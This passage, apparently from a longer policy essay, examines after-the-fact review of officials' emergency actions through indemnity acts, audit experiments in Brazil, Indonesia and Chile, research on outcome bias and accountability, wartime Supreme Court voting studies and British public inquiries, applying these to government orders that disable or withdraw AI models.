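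Congress responded with a law that made any order of the president a defense in every court, in civil and criminal cases, to claims over searches, seizures and arrests. It also set a two-year limit on bringing such claims. The public deliberation that Gross hopes for hardly took place. The House first passed the bill within an hour, with almost no debate. Opponents in the Senate talked through the night of March 2 until about five in the morning, when the presiding officer suddenly called a voice vote, declared the bill passed and refused to let anybody reopen the question. The House later held a long debate, but Randall describes it as little more than a general argument about the war and party policy.

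Thirty-seven members of the House protested that the law treated the zealous officer and the scoundrel alike and would encourage more lawless violence. The British Parliament had been more careful in its indemnity acts of 1801 and 1817, which followed suspensions of habeas corpus and covered only what officials had done in good faith and out of necessity.

A. V. Dicey, the English constitutional lawyer, wrote in 1885 that Acts of Indemnity were the highest use of Parliament's power. He thought officials could take only limited comfort from the hope of one, because relief would come later, might not come at all if the public suspected gross abuse, and depended on how broadly Parliament worded the act. But he recorded that for about a century, up to 1828, Parliament passed indemnity acts almost every year for Protestant dissenters who had taken public office without receiving the Church of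 England's sacrament, which the law required. Dissenters could safely assume that the next act would come, so the requirement lost much of its force.

### What deterrent remains when officials expect indemnity

Officials who expect an indemnity may still be deterred, depending largely on whom the legislature protects. The table uses the strong review system from the earlier example, in which the gain from abuse was 10 and the sanction was 100, discounted by a fifth for delay. The indemnity rates are invented.

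| | No indemnity | 90% of all officials protected | 90% of honest and 20% of abusive officials protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an abusive official bears the sanction | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Chance that an honest official bears the sanction | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Deterrent effect | 20 | 2 | 18.8 |
| Expected cost to an honest official | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An indemnity that mainly protects officials who acted in good faith can be better than none. It keeps nearly all of the deterrent against abuse, and the honest official, who gains 3 from acting, no longer has a reason to hold back. If the legislature protects almost everybody, as the 1863 law tried to do, abuse becomes worthwhile.

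The hard part is telling honest officials from abusive ones. A legislature is likely to judge this worst just after a crisis, when it shares the government's fears and often its party. Hostile courts can also judge it badly. By September 1865, some three thousand suits against Union officers were pending in Kentucky. Randall says many people there saw the suits as a way for angry secessionists to take revenge. Such suits threaten an honest officer about as much as an abusive one.

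Indemnity keeps more of the value of review when Congress repays the official after a ruling, because the victim is compensated and other officials learn where the limit lies. When Congress repaid Little, the owners of the *Flying Fish* kept their damages and the ruling that the seizure was illegal stood. The 1863 law, by contrast, was meant to defeat the victim's claim altogether, and a court that accepted the president's order as a defense did not have to decide whether the arrest was lawful. Congress did something similar in 2008 for telephone companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance.

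American law has since moved away from this arrangement. Under qualified immunity, a doctrine that dates from 1967, victims can hold officials liable for violating a constitutional right only if the right was "clearly established", as *Qualified Immunity and the Right to Petition* explains. Pfander and Hunt point out that judges now make the decision that Congress used to make, often without ruling on whether the official broke the law. When a claim against a federal official does succeed, the government pays almost automatically. Gross still counts such a payment as a form of ratification, and says the logic of personal liability holds even when payment is automatic. But liability no longer deters an official who knows that the government will pay, because that official faces none of the uncertainty on which Gross's argument depends.

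### A secretly disabled AI system

Suppose a private company runs an AI system that manages the computer networks of several hundred businesses. A government security official sees signs that criminals have taken control of the system and will use it to attack hospitals. No law lets her access the company's servers without a warrant. One night she has her staff break in and disable the system, and she tells nobody. The company assumes a technical fault caused the failure. Two weeks later the police arrest the criminals and find their plans. She then goes to the legislature, explains what she did and asks for an indemnity.

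She seems to meet the conditions of the extra-legal measures model, since the danger was grave, she acted for the public and she has confessed. But she confessed only once she knew she was right. If twenty officials did the same thing and eight turned out to be right, those eight would come forward and the legislature would forgive them all. The other twelve would keep quiet, and their victims would never learn why their systems failed. Every known case of lawbreaking would then look justified, and no official would have run much risk, because each could wait to see the result before deciding whether to confess.

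A deadline would fix most of this. If she had to send a sealed report to a judge or a legislative committee within a day, she would commit herself before knowing the outcome, and the criminals would still get no warning. Failing to send the report would be an offense in itself, which is easier to prove than a bad motive.

A later verdict can achieve more when the action is reversible. If her staff only cut the system's connections, a judge who read the report the next morning could order them restored, and the company would lose a day's business. If they erased the model and its backups, the legislature could decide only how to treat her and what to pay the company. Legislators would be tempted to forgive her, since refusing approval would not bring the model back. In both cases the company should be compensated, as the owners of the *Flying Fish* were, because it did nothing wrong, even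 if she was right to act.

Now suppose that the signs were misleading and nobody had planned an attack. Her evidence that night would have been the same, but a legislature that saw a ruined product and no criminals would probably refuse to approve her action because of outcome bias. A legislature could also make the opposite mistake and praise an official who disabled the system to punish a company for criticizing the government, but happened to stop a real attack. To avoid both mistakes, it would have to judge the messages and warnings from that night, and treat later arrests only as a clue to how good that evidence was.

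The legislature will seldom have arrests to judge by. If the official disables the system in time, the attack doesn't happen, and a successful prevention looks much like a false alarm. The legislature must then rely on evidence that the official's own agency holds, some of it secret, which makes the early report even more valuable.

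## Experiments on audits, inquiries and hindsight

Audits are the easiest kind of after-the-fact review to test because a government can choose whom to audit by lottery. Researchers can then compare officials who were picked with similar officials who were not, and see changes in conduct that a count of verdicts would miss. Commissions of inquiry are hard to assign by lottery, so researchers instead run experiments on members of the public who hear about them. Psychologists have also studied how people judge a decision once they know its outcome, and how people think when they expect to explain themselves.

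### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazilian mayors spend large sums of federal money under little federal supervision. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office, the CGU, began to audit them at random. It holds the draws in public, alongside the national lottery in Brasília, with a separate draw for each state among municipalities of up to 500,000 people. Ten to fifteen auditors spend one or two weeks in each place. They review a random selection of federal projects from the previous three or four years, going through accounts, visiting building sites and checking, for example, whether schools served the lunches they had money for. The CGU publishes its reports online and sends them to prosecutors, the federal police and the municipal legislature.

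By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, which were chosen at random. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the repeat audits to measure deterrence. They could observe corruption only where auditors went, so within each draw they compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time.

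Auditors found 7.9 percent fewer corrupt acts in the places that had been audited before. Mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored medical equipment, did not measurably fall. An earlier audit also raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20 percent, roughly 30 extra cases on a base of 140.

The 8 percent figure probably understates the program's effect, because mayors also learned from their neighbors' audits. Each additional audited neighbor was associated with 7.5 percent less corruption in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but neighbors' audits made no difference in municipalities with no local media. Avis and colleagues repeat a political blogger's story that one mayor left in a small plane when the radio announced the arrest of a mayor in a nearby town.

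Mayors could not easily know their odds of being audited. The CGU held as many as seven draws in some years and only one in others, and the chance of an audit during a mayor's term ranged from about 9 percent in one state to 26 percent in another. So an audit, or news of one in a neighboring municipality, probably made mayors think that another was more likely.

Avis and colleagues considered several explanations for the fall. Voters might have removed corrupt mayors, or mayors might have feared losing the next election, being prosecuted or being disgraced. To rule out the first explanation, the researchers looked at mayors who were audited twice with no election in between. Corruption was still 12.7 percent lower than in places without an earlier audit. Mayors in their second term, who could not run again, responded about as strongly as those in their first. The researchers then fitted a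 mathematical model of mayors' and voters' choices to the data. In the model, legal and other non-electoral consequences accounted for 72 percent of the fall.

That last figure depends on the model's assumptions, and some of the comparisons behind it are imprecise. It covers damage to reputation as well as court cases. Even so, the rise in legal action makes the explanation plausible, especially since the rise was larger, at 35 percent, in municipalities with their own judicial district.

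In 2009 the CGU also tested the threat of audits directly by telling 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Waste or corruption in their purchasing fell by about 20 percent. Predictable audits may have less effect. Avis and colleagues cite research from Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect disappeared in later rounds.

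### Certain audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, went further and raised the chance of a government audit from about 4 percent to 100 percent in a randomly chosen group of villages. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java, each about to build a road with money from a national program. Officials in the chosen villages learned that auditors would come after the money had been allocated but before building began.

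To measure theft, Olken had engineers dig ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. He compared the results with the village's accounts. Some material always disappears during construction, so the team also built four short test roads without any theft to measure the normal loss.

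In villages with the usual audit risk, about 28 percent of the reported spending on roads was missing. Guaranteeing an audit cut this by about eight percentage points. The estimate for the road alone drops to about five points and loses statistical significance when Olken compares villages only within the groups he used for the random assignment. The result that includes drains, walls and other side projects holds up.

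Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction. They visited others only afterward, when Olken's engineers had already taken their measurements. Missing spending fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the reduction seems to have come from the expectation of an audit rather than from anything the auditors did on arrival. This effect, deterrence in the strict sense, is much harder to observe in the history of emergency powers.

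But almost 20 percent of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of villages, usually a missing receipt or a skipped purchasing procedure, which is embarrassing but doesn't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. The main penalty was that the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken found the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. He estimated that only about 6 percent of spending would be missing in those villages. A guaranteed audit thus had limited effect unless someone could impose a sanction.

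The certainty of an audit also made relatives of village officials eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. The average household's chance was 30 percent. The auditors didn't check who was related to whom. Olken is cautious about calling this corruption, because officials who feared an audit might have hired relatives as reliable workers. He thinks favoritism is more likely, partly because other well-connected villagers got no similar increase.

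Olken also tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but total missing spending barely changed. Theft of wages fell, while theft of materials did not. Villagers had a personal interest in recovering their own pay, but each would have gained only a little from better gravel. Users of a withdrawn AI model likewise have little individual reason to sue.

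Threatening an audit can cost much less than carrying one out. Engel, Jordán and colleagues (2023) tested such a threat in *Audit threats and year-end spending by government agencies*. Two weeks before the end of the financial year, when agencies may rush to use up their budgets, the head of Chile's national audit office sent 100 randomly chosen agencies a letter with accounting instructions and a warning of audits. These agencies reduced their year-end spending compared with 100 that received no letter. The reduction alone doesn't establish that they cut only waste, since a nervous manager may also cancel a useful purchase.

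### More emergencies after an audit

Another Chilean study is more relevant to emergency decisions. Chilean public bodies can buy goods through an open auction or directly from a supplier they choose. The government had been urging them to use auctions, which are more transparent, but *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that audits led them to use auctions less.

This study came close to a randomized experiment. In 2011 and 2012 the audit office gave public bodies a secret score, based mainly on size, and audited more of those above certain cutoffs. Bodies just above a cutoff are much like those just below it, so the researchers compared the two groups. Those just above were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. The share of their spending that went through auctions was 7 to 9 points lower, and the share through direct contracts was 6 to 8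 points higher. Their contracts went more often to small and local firms and to suppliers that had sold to the same body before.

Officials who buy directly must give one of 21 reasons listed in the rules. Over half of the increase was in "emergency" purchases, which rose by four or five percentage points from about one percent of spending. Chile's rules include a warning that officials overuse the emergency reason. An auditor can rarely prove later that a purchase was not urgent, and officials can make almost any purchase urgent by delaying it.

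The cause seems to have been the auditors' checklist, which had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and between four and seven for direct contracts. To confirm this, the audit office carried out extra audits in which it recorded every check. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many infractions. An official who had just been audited could see that auctions, the recommended method, were also the most likely to get them into trouble.

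Few officials expected a formal penalty. But in a survey of 213 purchasing officers, 73 percent considered the overall consequences of an infraction, including harm to their careers and standing, at least as bad as losing 5 percent of the next year's income. Being reviewed changed the officials' behavior in a direction that the reviewers did not want. The effect was about half as large in the following year.

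Officials who act against AI companies face a similar choice. A formal proceeding with notice, evidence and a hearing has dozens of steps that a court or inspector general could later criticize, while a telephone call followed by a short letter has very few. If reviewers check each step for errors but accept the claim of urgency, officials have a reason to declare an emergency. Gerardino and colleagues suggest examining the justification for the shorter procedure in more depth, auditing its heavy users more often, or punishing its misuse more severely. For rapid AI actions, this would mean that reviewers check whether the situation was urgent before they check the paperwork.

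### Whether the public believes an inquiry

Politicians are often suspected of appointing inquiries to protect themselves. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, tested two versions of this idea in web surveys of 474 British citizens. All read a newspaper-style story about an invented drug, Nerpo, which the health department had approved but was slow to withdraw after a warning from the United States. He based the story on a 1980s scandal over an arthritis drug.

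In the first experiment, half the participants also read that the minister had appointed a senior judge to lead an inquiry. This did not change how responsible they held the minister, or the department and agency beneath him. If such an appointment deflects blame, they should have held the minister less responsible.

In the second experiment, participants read a verdict on the affair saying either that the department had acted reasonably or that it had made a series of mistakes. Each verdict had the same wording whether it was attributed to the judge's inquiry or to a politician's speech. The critical verdict increased blame and the favorable one reduced it, but attributing a verdict to the judge gave it no more influence than attributing it to the politician.

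The results for credibility were more lopsided. Participants rated how biased each verdict was, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan turned their answers into a ten-point credibility scale.

| Source of the verdict | Cleared the department | Criticized the department |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |

Participants found a judge who criticized the department far more credible than a politician, but a judge who cleared it hardly more credible than one. They also considered the critical verdicts more accurate, so it goes a little too far to conclude that people believe a report when they like its conclusion. They may have read the story, decided fairly that the department was at fault, and then doubted a judge who disagreed. The experiment used only one story, so it can't show whether people would trust a favorable report on a case where the government seemed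 to have acted well.

Something similar happened to Lord Hutton, the judge who investigated the 2003 death of David Kelly, a British government weapons scientist. While he was hearing evidence, journalists and politicians expected him to criticize the government and praised his independence. After his report largely cleared the government, many of the same people treated him as a servant of the establishment, and polls on the prime minister's honesty barely changed.

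Governments may therefore get less public approval from a favorable report than critics of inquiries assume. They may still gain time if an inquiry takes the subject out of the news for two years, but Sulitzeanu-Kenan did not test this because he measured blame right after people had read about the inquiry's appointment. If a critical report damages a reputation and a favorable one does little to restore it, an official who acted properly has less to gain from proving good faith.

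### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias makes matters worse for the same official. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor recommended heart surgery to a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

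Across seven such pairs, a success raised the rating by 0.7 points on average. Baron and Hershey had told the students to judge the quality of the thinking and given them the same odds that the doctor had. In a real case, a reviewer often doesn't know what the official knew, and then a bad result is fair evidence that something went wrong. Baron and Hershey accept this, but they object to counting the result when the reviewer has all the facts that the decision-maker had.

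Hindsight bias makes people think, once something has happened, that it was always likely. A reviewer with outcome bias may know the odds and still condemn a sensible gamble because it failed. Inquiries are vulnerable to both biases, and they start from an unrepresentative set of cases, because governments seldom set up a commission to study a decision that turned out well.

The original study had only twenty students, and each saw both endings, so some simply remembered and repeated their earlier rating. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery cases with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending, which is closer to the position of an inquiry. The bias was larger. Ratings after success and failure differed by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. Even participants who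 said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of about 0.6, although there were so few of them that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1.

Telling a commission to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough. A better method would be to give one group of reviewers the evidence from the day of the decision, without telling them what happened next, and ask whether the order was justified. This is easy for an obscure case but nearly impossible for a famous one, because reviewers already know the outcome. The experiments also used ordinary people making quick judgments that had no consequences, so judges or investigators who spend months with the documents may do better.

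Officials can anticipate the bias, too. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They suggest that people consider the eventual result when they choose, and expect to feel better about an effort that ends in success, regardless of how much it contributed. An official in a crisis that will probably end badly may therefore put too little effort into raising the odds of success from 10 to 20 percent.

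Outcome bias could also make officials too quick to act. Suppose a security official is deciding whether to order an AI model offline because of a 2 percent risk of a serious attack. If she does nothing and the attack comes, an inquiry will probably blame her. If she issues the order and no attack comes, many people will suffer small losses, but few will demand an investigation. An official who expects this has good reason to order the model offline even when the risk is too small to justify it.

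### Expecting to explain a decision

The case for after-the-fact review assumes that people decide more carefully when they know they will have to explain themselves. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

The effect of having to explain a decision depends mostly on timing and audience. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views and believe it cares about accuracy and how they reached their decision. People who know the audience's views tend to move toward them. People who learn only after committing themselves that they must explain a decision tend to look for arguments to defend it.

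Results outside the laboratory can be even less encouraging. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to rely on the most accurate information, and sometimes encouraged them to favor whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Hall (2015) reviews research on accountability at work and lists wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among its side effects.

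A rapid AI action meets few of the helpful conditions. An official may have ninety minutes to decide and a superior whose opinion is already obvious. The superior is a closer audience than the judge who might review the order. If the court assigns cases at random, the official at least doesn't know which judge will hear the case, so can't tailor the decision to that judge's views.

These findings also complicate the proposal that an emergency order should lapse unless written reasons follow within a day. By then the official has committed herself to the order and is likely to write a defense of it. To improve the decision itself, she would have to write before signing, even if only a few lines on the evidence, the strongest reason against the order and the milder measures she considered.

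### From road gravel to emergency orders

The audit trials are the strongest evidence so far that review can deter misconduct, but they concern officials who handle money repeatedly, under rules that define theft. Olken could check a village's claims against the gravel in its road, but a reviewer of an order to withdraw an AI model has no such measure. Two competent reviewers with the same evidence may disagree about whether a weakness in the model's safeguards was serious enough to justify the order.

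In Brazil, audits reduced corruption but had no measurable effect on mismanagement. The threat of exposure may well deter an official from using an emergency order to punish a critic, which resembles a mayor's corruption. The Brazilian results give little reason to expect that the prospect of review will prevent an official from misreading a technical report, which is more like a clerk filling in a form badly. The same prediction follows from the deterrence condition for people who don't know that they are doing wrong.

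The small number of decisions is another obstacle. If a government issued a dozen emergency orders about AI each year, an 8 percent reduction would mean about one fewer order, which researchers could not distinguish from chance. Nor could officials estimate the odds of a review from one or two cases. But so few people make these decisions that all of them might hear about a single well-publicized review, as neighboring mayors in Brazil heard about audits on local radio.

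Some fast decisions about AI do recur often enough for an audit lottery. OpenAI's staff, for example, have thirty minutes to dismiss a security alarm or pause the activity. An outside auditor could draw past alarms at random, including dismissed ones, and judge each decision from the messages and logs of that half hour before learning what had caused the alarm. The Chilean study suggests that the auditor should question dismissals as closely as pauses, because otherwise staff would soon have a reason to dismiss more alarms.

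## Studies of many court rulings, inquiries and inspectors general

To look beyond a few famous cases, researchers collect hundreds of court rulings, or dozens of inquiries, and compare them after adjusting for the differences they can measure. These studies cover real national emergencies, which the audit trials did not. But litigants, judges and ministers chose which emergency orders were reviewed, often with an interest in the result, so it is harder to tell cause from coincidence.

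### Supreme Court votes in wartime

Most American legal scholars believe that judges give way to the government in wartime. Their evidence used to consist of a few famous rulings, such as *Korematsu*. Epstein, Ho and colleagues complained in *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005) that scholars had not explained how they picked these cases and had often ignored similar cases from peacetime. They compared this omission to studying whether smoking causes cancer by looking only at smokers.

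Their own data covered all 3,344 rights and liberties cases that the Supreme Court heard between October 1941 and the spring of 2002 and decided with a signed opinion. The claims included unlawful police searches, racial discrimination and free speech. A case counted as wartime if the Court heard argument during the Second World War, the Korean, Vietnam or Gulf War, or the first five months of the war in Afghanistan. The researchers used the date of argument because the justices take their first vote within a few days of it and rarely reverse the result later. In all, 23 percent of the cases counted as wartime.

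Comparing win rates directly would have been misleading because the longer wars of the period coincided with liberal Courts, which might have favored claimants even in peacetime. To account for this, Epstein and colleagues estimated the probability that a case like each one would come up in wartime, based on the politics of the Court's middle justice, the year, the lower court's ruling and the case's news coverage. They then paired each wartime case with the peacetime case that had the closest probability, and dropped the unpaired cases. If the paired cases are alike in everything else that matters, the difference in their outcomes is the effect of the war.

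The table gives their estimates of how much a war changed a claimant's chance of winning, in percentage points. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Method | Cases unrelated to the war | Cases arising from the war |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of all cases | −7 (3), 3,210 cases | +9 (9), 134 cases |
| Exact matches on everything but the year | −7 (3), 1,549 cases | +8 (11), 88 cases |
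| Exact matches, including the year | −16 (7), 209 cases | No estimate |
| Closest score | −11 (4), 814 cases | −2 (13), 62 cases |
| Closest score, with a further adjustment | −10 (3), 814 cases | −1 (12), 62 cases |

In cases unrelated to the war, claimants were about ten percentage points less likely to win. The Court has sided with claimants in roughly 49 percent of cases since 1953, so with a drop of that size, about one in five claimants who would have won would lose instead. The drop was largest, at 13 points, in cases about the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion.

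Surprisingly, Epstein and colleagues found no effect in the 134 cases that arose directly from a war, such as disputes over the draft, antiwar protests or property that the military had seized. They subtitled their article "How War Affects Only Non-War Cases".

That conclusion is stronger than their data support. The matched comparison of war-related cases has only 62 cases and a standard error of 12 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 23. The data fit a fall of ten points, the same as in ordinary cases. The researchers say they would have found a large effect if there had been one, but this is true only of a very large one.

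They suggest that justices in war-related cases avoid weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress had authorized what the president did. They admit they formed this idea after seeing the results, so the same results can't test it. They also checked whether the Court's politics, which normally predict its rulings well, had less influence in war-related cases. The estimated influence was 6 points in those cases and 15 in ordinary ones, but the war-related estimate came from about a hundred cases and has a standard error of 12.

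In *Voting For The President*, Howell and Ahmed (2012) studied whether Supreme Court justices side with the president more often in wartime, a question closer to the subject of emergency orders. They collected about 2,200 cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the US government, a cabinet member or the president was a party. Many of these mattered little to the president of the day, so they singled out the cases that the solicitor general, the government's chief lawyer before the Court, had argued in person. These made up just under 13 percent of the total.

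The study compared the votes of the same justice under the same president before and after the country entered or left a war. In the solicitor general's cases, justices were seven or eight percentage points more likely to vote for the government during a war, but this estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. War made no measurable difference in the government's other cases.

Separating statutory from constitutional cases made the results clearer. In statutory cases, which turn on what a law passed by Congress allows, justices were 14 to 15 percentage points more likely to side with the government in wartime, while in constitutional cases they were no more likely to do so. Other statistical methods put the statutory effect between 11 and 23 points, and it was statistically significant in every version. However, the solicitor general argued only 282 cases, 99 of them in wartime, and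 only some of these were statutory. The estimates for constitutional cases are precise enough to make a rise of 15 points unlikely, but a rise of ten is still possible.

Howell and Ahmed take this as support for scholars who think that justices don't want to write wartime exceptions into the Constitution, where they would be hard to remove. Reading a statute in the government's favor is safer, because Congress can amend it. An order to withdraw an AI model under export-control law would raise mainly statutory questions, where the deference was greatest. But the study measured the effect of major wars, and judges may not treat a dispute over a model's safeguards as comparable.

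The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Epstein and colleagues also checked cases in which the federal government was a party, and found that the Court didn't favor it more in wartime. Howell and Ahmed found the same for the great majority of government cases, with extra wartime deference only in the few that a president probably cared about. However, they wrongly describe the earlier study as finding the strongest effect in cases tied directly to a war, where it had found none.

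Research on other courts gives no clearer answer. Howell and Ahmed describe 2006 work by Tom Clark, who found that federal appeals judges were more likely to rule against the government in wartime in civil cases brought against it. They also describe Nancy Staudt's book on tax cases, in which she found the Supreme Court about four points more favorable to the government when Congress had to prepare the nation for a war, but no more favorable during the fighting.

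The voting studies are fairly reassuring about Justice Jackson's warning in *Korematsu* that wartime rulings become precedents. Epstein and colleagues found that support for rights claims recovered when a war ended, and that the effect didn't grow from one war to the next. Howell and Ahmed found that deference fell at the end of a war nearly as much as it had risen at the start. But average votes are a poor measure of a precedent's influence. In 2001 President George W. Bush justified his order on military commissions partly by citing a 1942 ruling about Nazi saboteurs, and one such use may matter more than a change of a few points in the average vote.

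### Which disputes reach the judges

Both voting studies cover only disputes that reached the Supreme Court. People tend to sue when they think they have a fair chance of winning, and to settle or give up when they don't. If judges become more deferential in wartime, challengers with weaker cases will not sue, and the win rate may hardly change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten very strong and thirty fairly strong challenges to government orders arise each year, and that challengers sue only if they have at least an even chance of winning. In peacetime, the very strong cases have an 80 percent chance and the fairly strong ones 60 percent. All forty challengers sue and 26 win, a success rate of 65 percent. In wartime, judges become tougher, and every challenger's chance falls by twenty percentage points. The thirty with fairly strong cases now have a 40 percent chance and don't sue.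 The other ten sue and six win, a success rate of 60 percent. A researcher would report a fall of five points in the success rate, although each challenger's chance had fallen by twenty points and the number of successful challenges had dropped from 26 to six.

The bias can run in either direction. If the government takes more extreme measures in wartime, the challenges that reach the Court may be unusually strong. Claimants should then win more often, so a study that finds them winning less will understate how deferential the justices have become. If weaker challenges reach the Court, the study will overstate that deference. The justices also choose most of their own cases, which adds to the difficulty because they can leave an awkward one until the danger has passed. They heard 72 of the 134 war-related cases in peacetime.

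Both teams tried to check for this. Epstein and colleagues looked at cases about police searches, where earlier research had established which facts sway the justices, and found much the same facts in war and peace. That is somewhat reassuring, but a routine car search is very different from a wartime emergency order. Howell and Ahmed found that the Court heard 2.2 cases a month involving the government in wartime and 2.6 in peacetime, and that the solicitor general argued about the same number in both. These counts make a change as drastic as the one in the example less likely, but the Court takes so few cases that it could fill its calendar even if suits in the lower courts fell by half.

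A vote for the government may also reflect the Court's weakness more than its agreement. While the saboteurs' case was before the Court in 1942, Justice Owen Roberts reportedly warned his colleagues that President Franklin Roosevelt intended to have the men shot even if the Court didn't acknowledge his authority. Epstein and colleagues tell this story to explain why some scholars expect judges to avoid rulings that a president might ignore. If judges act on that fear, a high approval rate will be weak evidence that the orders were lawful.

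Neither study followed what officials did next. Howell and Ahmed's 15 points describe how justices voted, and an official who lost may have stopped, found another legal basis or carried on regardless. When an appeals court allowed Zacarias Moussaoui, a defendant in the September 11 case, to question a captured al-Qaeda member, the Justice Department defied the order. To measure deterrence, researchers would need a list of emergency orders, including unchallenged ones, and would have to check whether officials issued fewer or narrower orders after a defeat. One way to do this is to study courts that assign cases to judges at random. Some officials will get a strict judge and others a lenient one by chance, so any lasting difference in their later orders would be the effect of the ruling.

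### When ministers appoint an inquiry

A British minister has even more freedom to choose what to review. The Inquiries Act 2005 requires little more than that the events have caused, or could cause, public concern. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010) studied which events get an inquiry. He used newspapers from 1984 to 2003 to identify public controversies, and compared those that led to an inquiry with a random sample of the 620 that didn't. Epidemiologists use the same method to study rare diseases.

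He found that three things strongly influenced the decision to hold an inquiry: ministers' wish to avoid blame in the short term, the amount of media attention and the government's popularity. None of the three measures how serious the wrongdoing was. Whether an official who abuses an emergency power faces an inquiry therefore depends heavily on whether newspapers cover the story and how much an inquiry would harm the minister. Inquiries are also a poor sample of official misconduct, so we can't learn how often officials misbehave by counting how many inquiries criticized the government.

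Critics often accuse ministers of using inquiries to kick a problem "into the long grass", where the public will forget about it. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) examined this by following media coverage of 40 British events between 1984 and 2003. Ministers appointed a public inquiry into 18 of them and none into the other 22.

Coverage of almost any scandal fades, so he tested whether it faded faster after an inquiry began. He modeled coverage as a function of the time since the event, whether there was an inquiry, and the product of the two. A negative coefficient on the product would mean that coverage declined faster for events with an inquiry, as critics claimed. He found no difference in the rate of decline.

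This is useful evidence against a popular belief, but it comes from only 40 events. Media attention also influences which events get an inquiry, so the 18 may have been different kinds of story from the 22. An inquiry might also help a minister in ways that press coverage doesn't capture. Some scholars argue that it can block other investigations, such as a parliamentary committee's, because of rules against interfering with one already under way.

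Sulitzeanu-Kenan left out inquiries into the actions of an earlier government of another party. He assumed that ministers set these up to claim credit, since the blame would fall on their rivals. In 1998, for example, Tony Blair's Labour government set up the second inquiry into Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civilians in Northern Ireland in January 1972 under a Conservative government. Such inquiries give officials a further reason to fear review, because another party may later decide whether to investigate. But most of those officials will have retired if the review begins 26 years later.

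### What inquiries cost and what follows them

Britain now has more inquiries than ever. The Institute for Government counted 27 under way in December 2025, of which the UK government had set up 19, the Scottish government six and the Northern Ireland executive two. Governments across the UK launched 63 in the twenty years from 2005, up from 41 in the previous twenty. On January 19, 2026, a minister gave the House of Lords a lower count of 21 inquiries, 16 of them active, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates. She may have left out the inquiries in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

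Completed inquiries since 2005 have cost £727 million. The COVID-19 inquiry had cost more than £192 million by the end of 2025, and the government had spent another £100 million responding to it, over half of it on lawyers. The prime minister announced the inquiry in May 2021, but it didn't hold its first public hearing until June 2023, and the Institute for Government doesn't expect a final report before 2027. The institute also complains that inquiries record their costs in different ways, which makes it hard to compare them or learn which methods save money.

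The inquiry into the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, took seven years. In that time Britain had five prime ministers, and seven ministers in turn ran the department responsible for the inquiry. The people who receive an inquiry's recommendations are therefore rarely the ones who asked for them.

Most inquiry recommendations are not adopted. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which is investigating events at a hospital where a nurse murdered babies, reviewed the recommendations of 29 earlier inquiries dating back to 1994 and found that governments and public bodies had adopted 302 of more than 1,400, or roughly a fifth. The figure needs caution because it counts a minor change to a form the same as a new law, and some of the rejected proposals may have been bad ones. An adopted recommendation shows at most that an institution learned something, not that any official became more careful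 for fear of the next inquiry.

A House of Lords committee that examined the inquiry system in 2024 found that ignoring recommendations could lead to deaths. It concluded that Britain might have avoided the deaths at the Mid Staffordshire hospitals if the authorities had acted on the 2001 report about children's heart surgery in Bristol. It said much the same about Grenfell, where the warning had come from a 2013 inquest into an earlier fire at another London block, Lakanal House. Nobody can prove such claims, but a second, similar disaster suggests that the authorities learned too little from the review of the first.

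Some inquiry chairs have tried to enforce their own findings. Sir Brian Langstaff, who led the inquiry into infected blood products, kept it open after his final report to monitor the government's response. He could do this only because his terms of reference happened to cover the adequacy of that response. The Grenfell inquiry asked the government to publish a record of all inquiry recommendations and its progress on them. The government created a web page, but by December 2025 the page tracked the recommendations of only four inquiries and otherwise just linked to reports.

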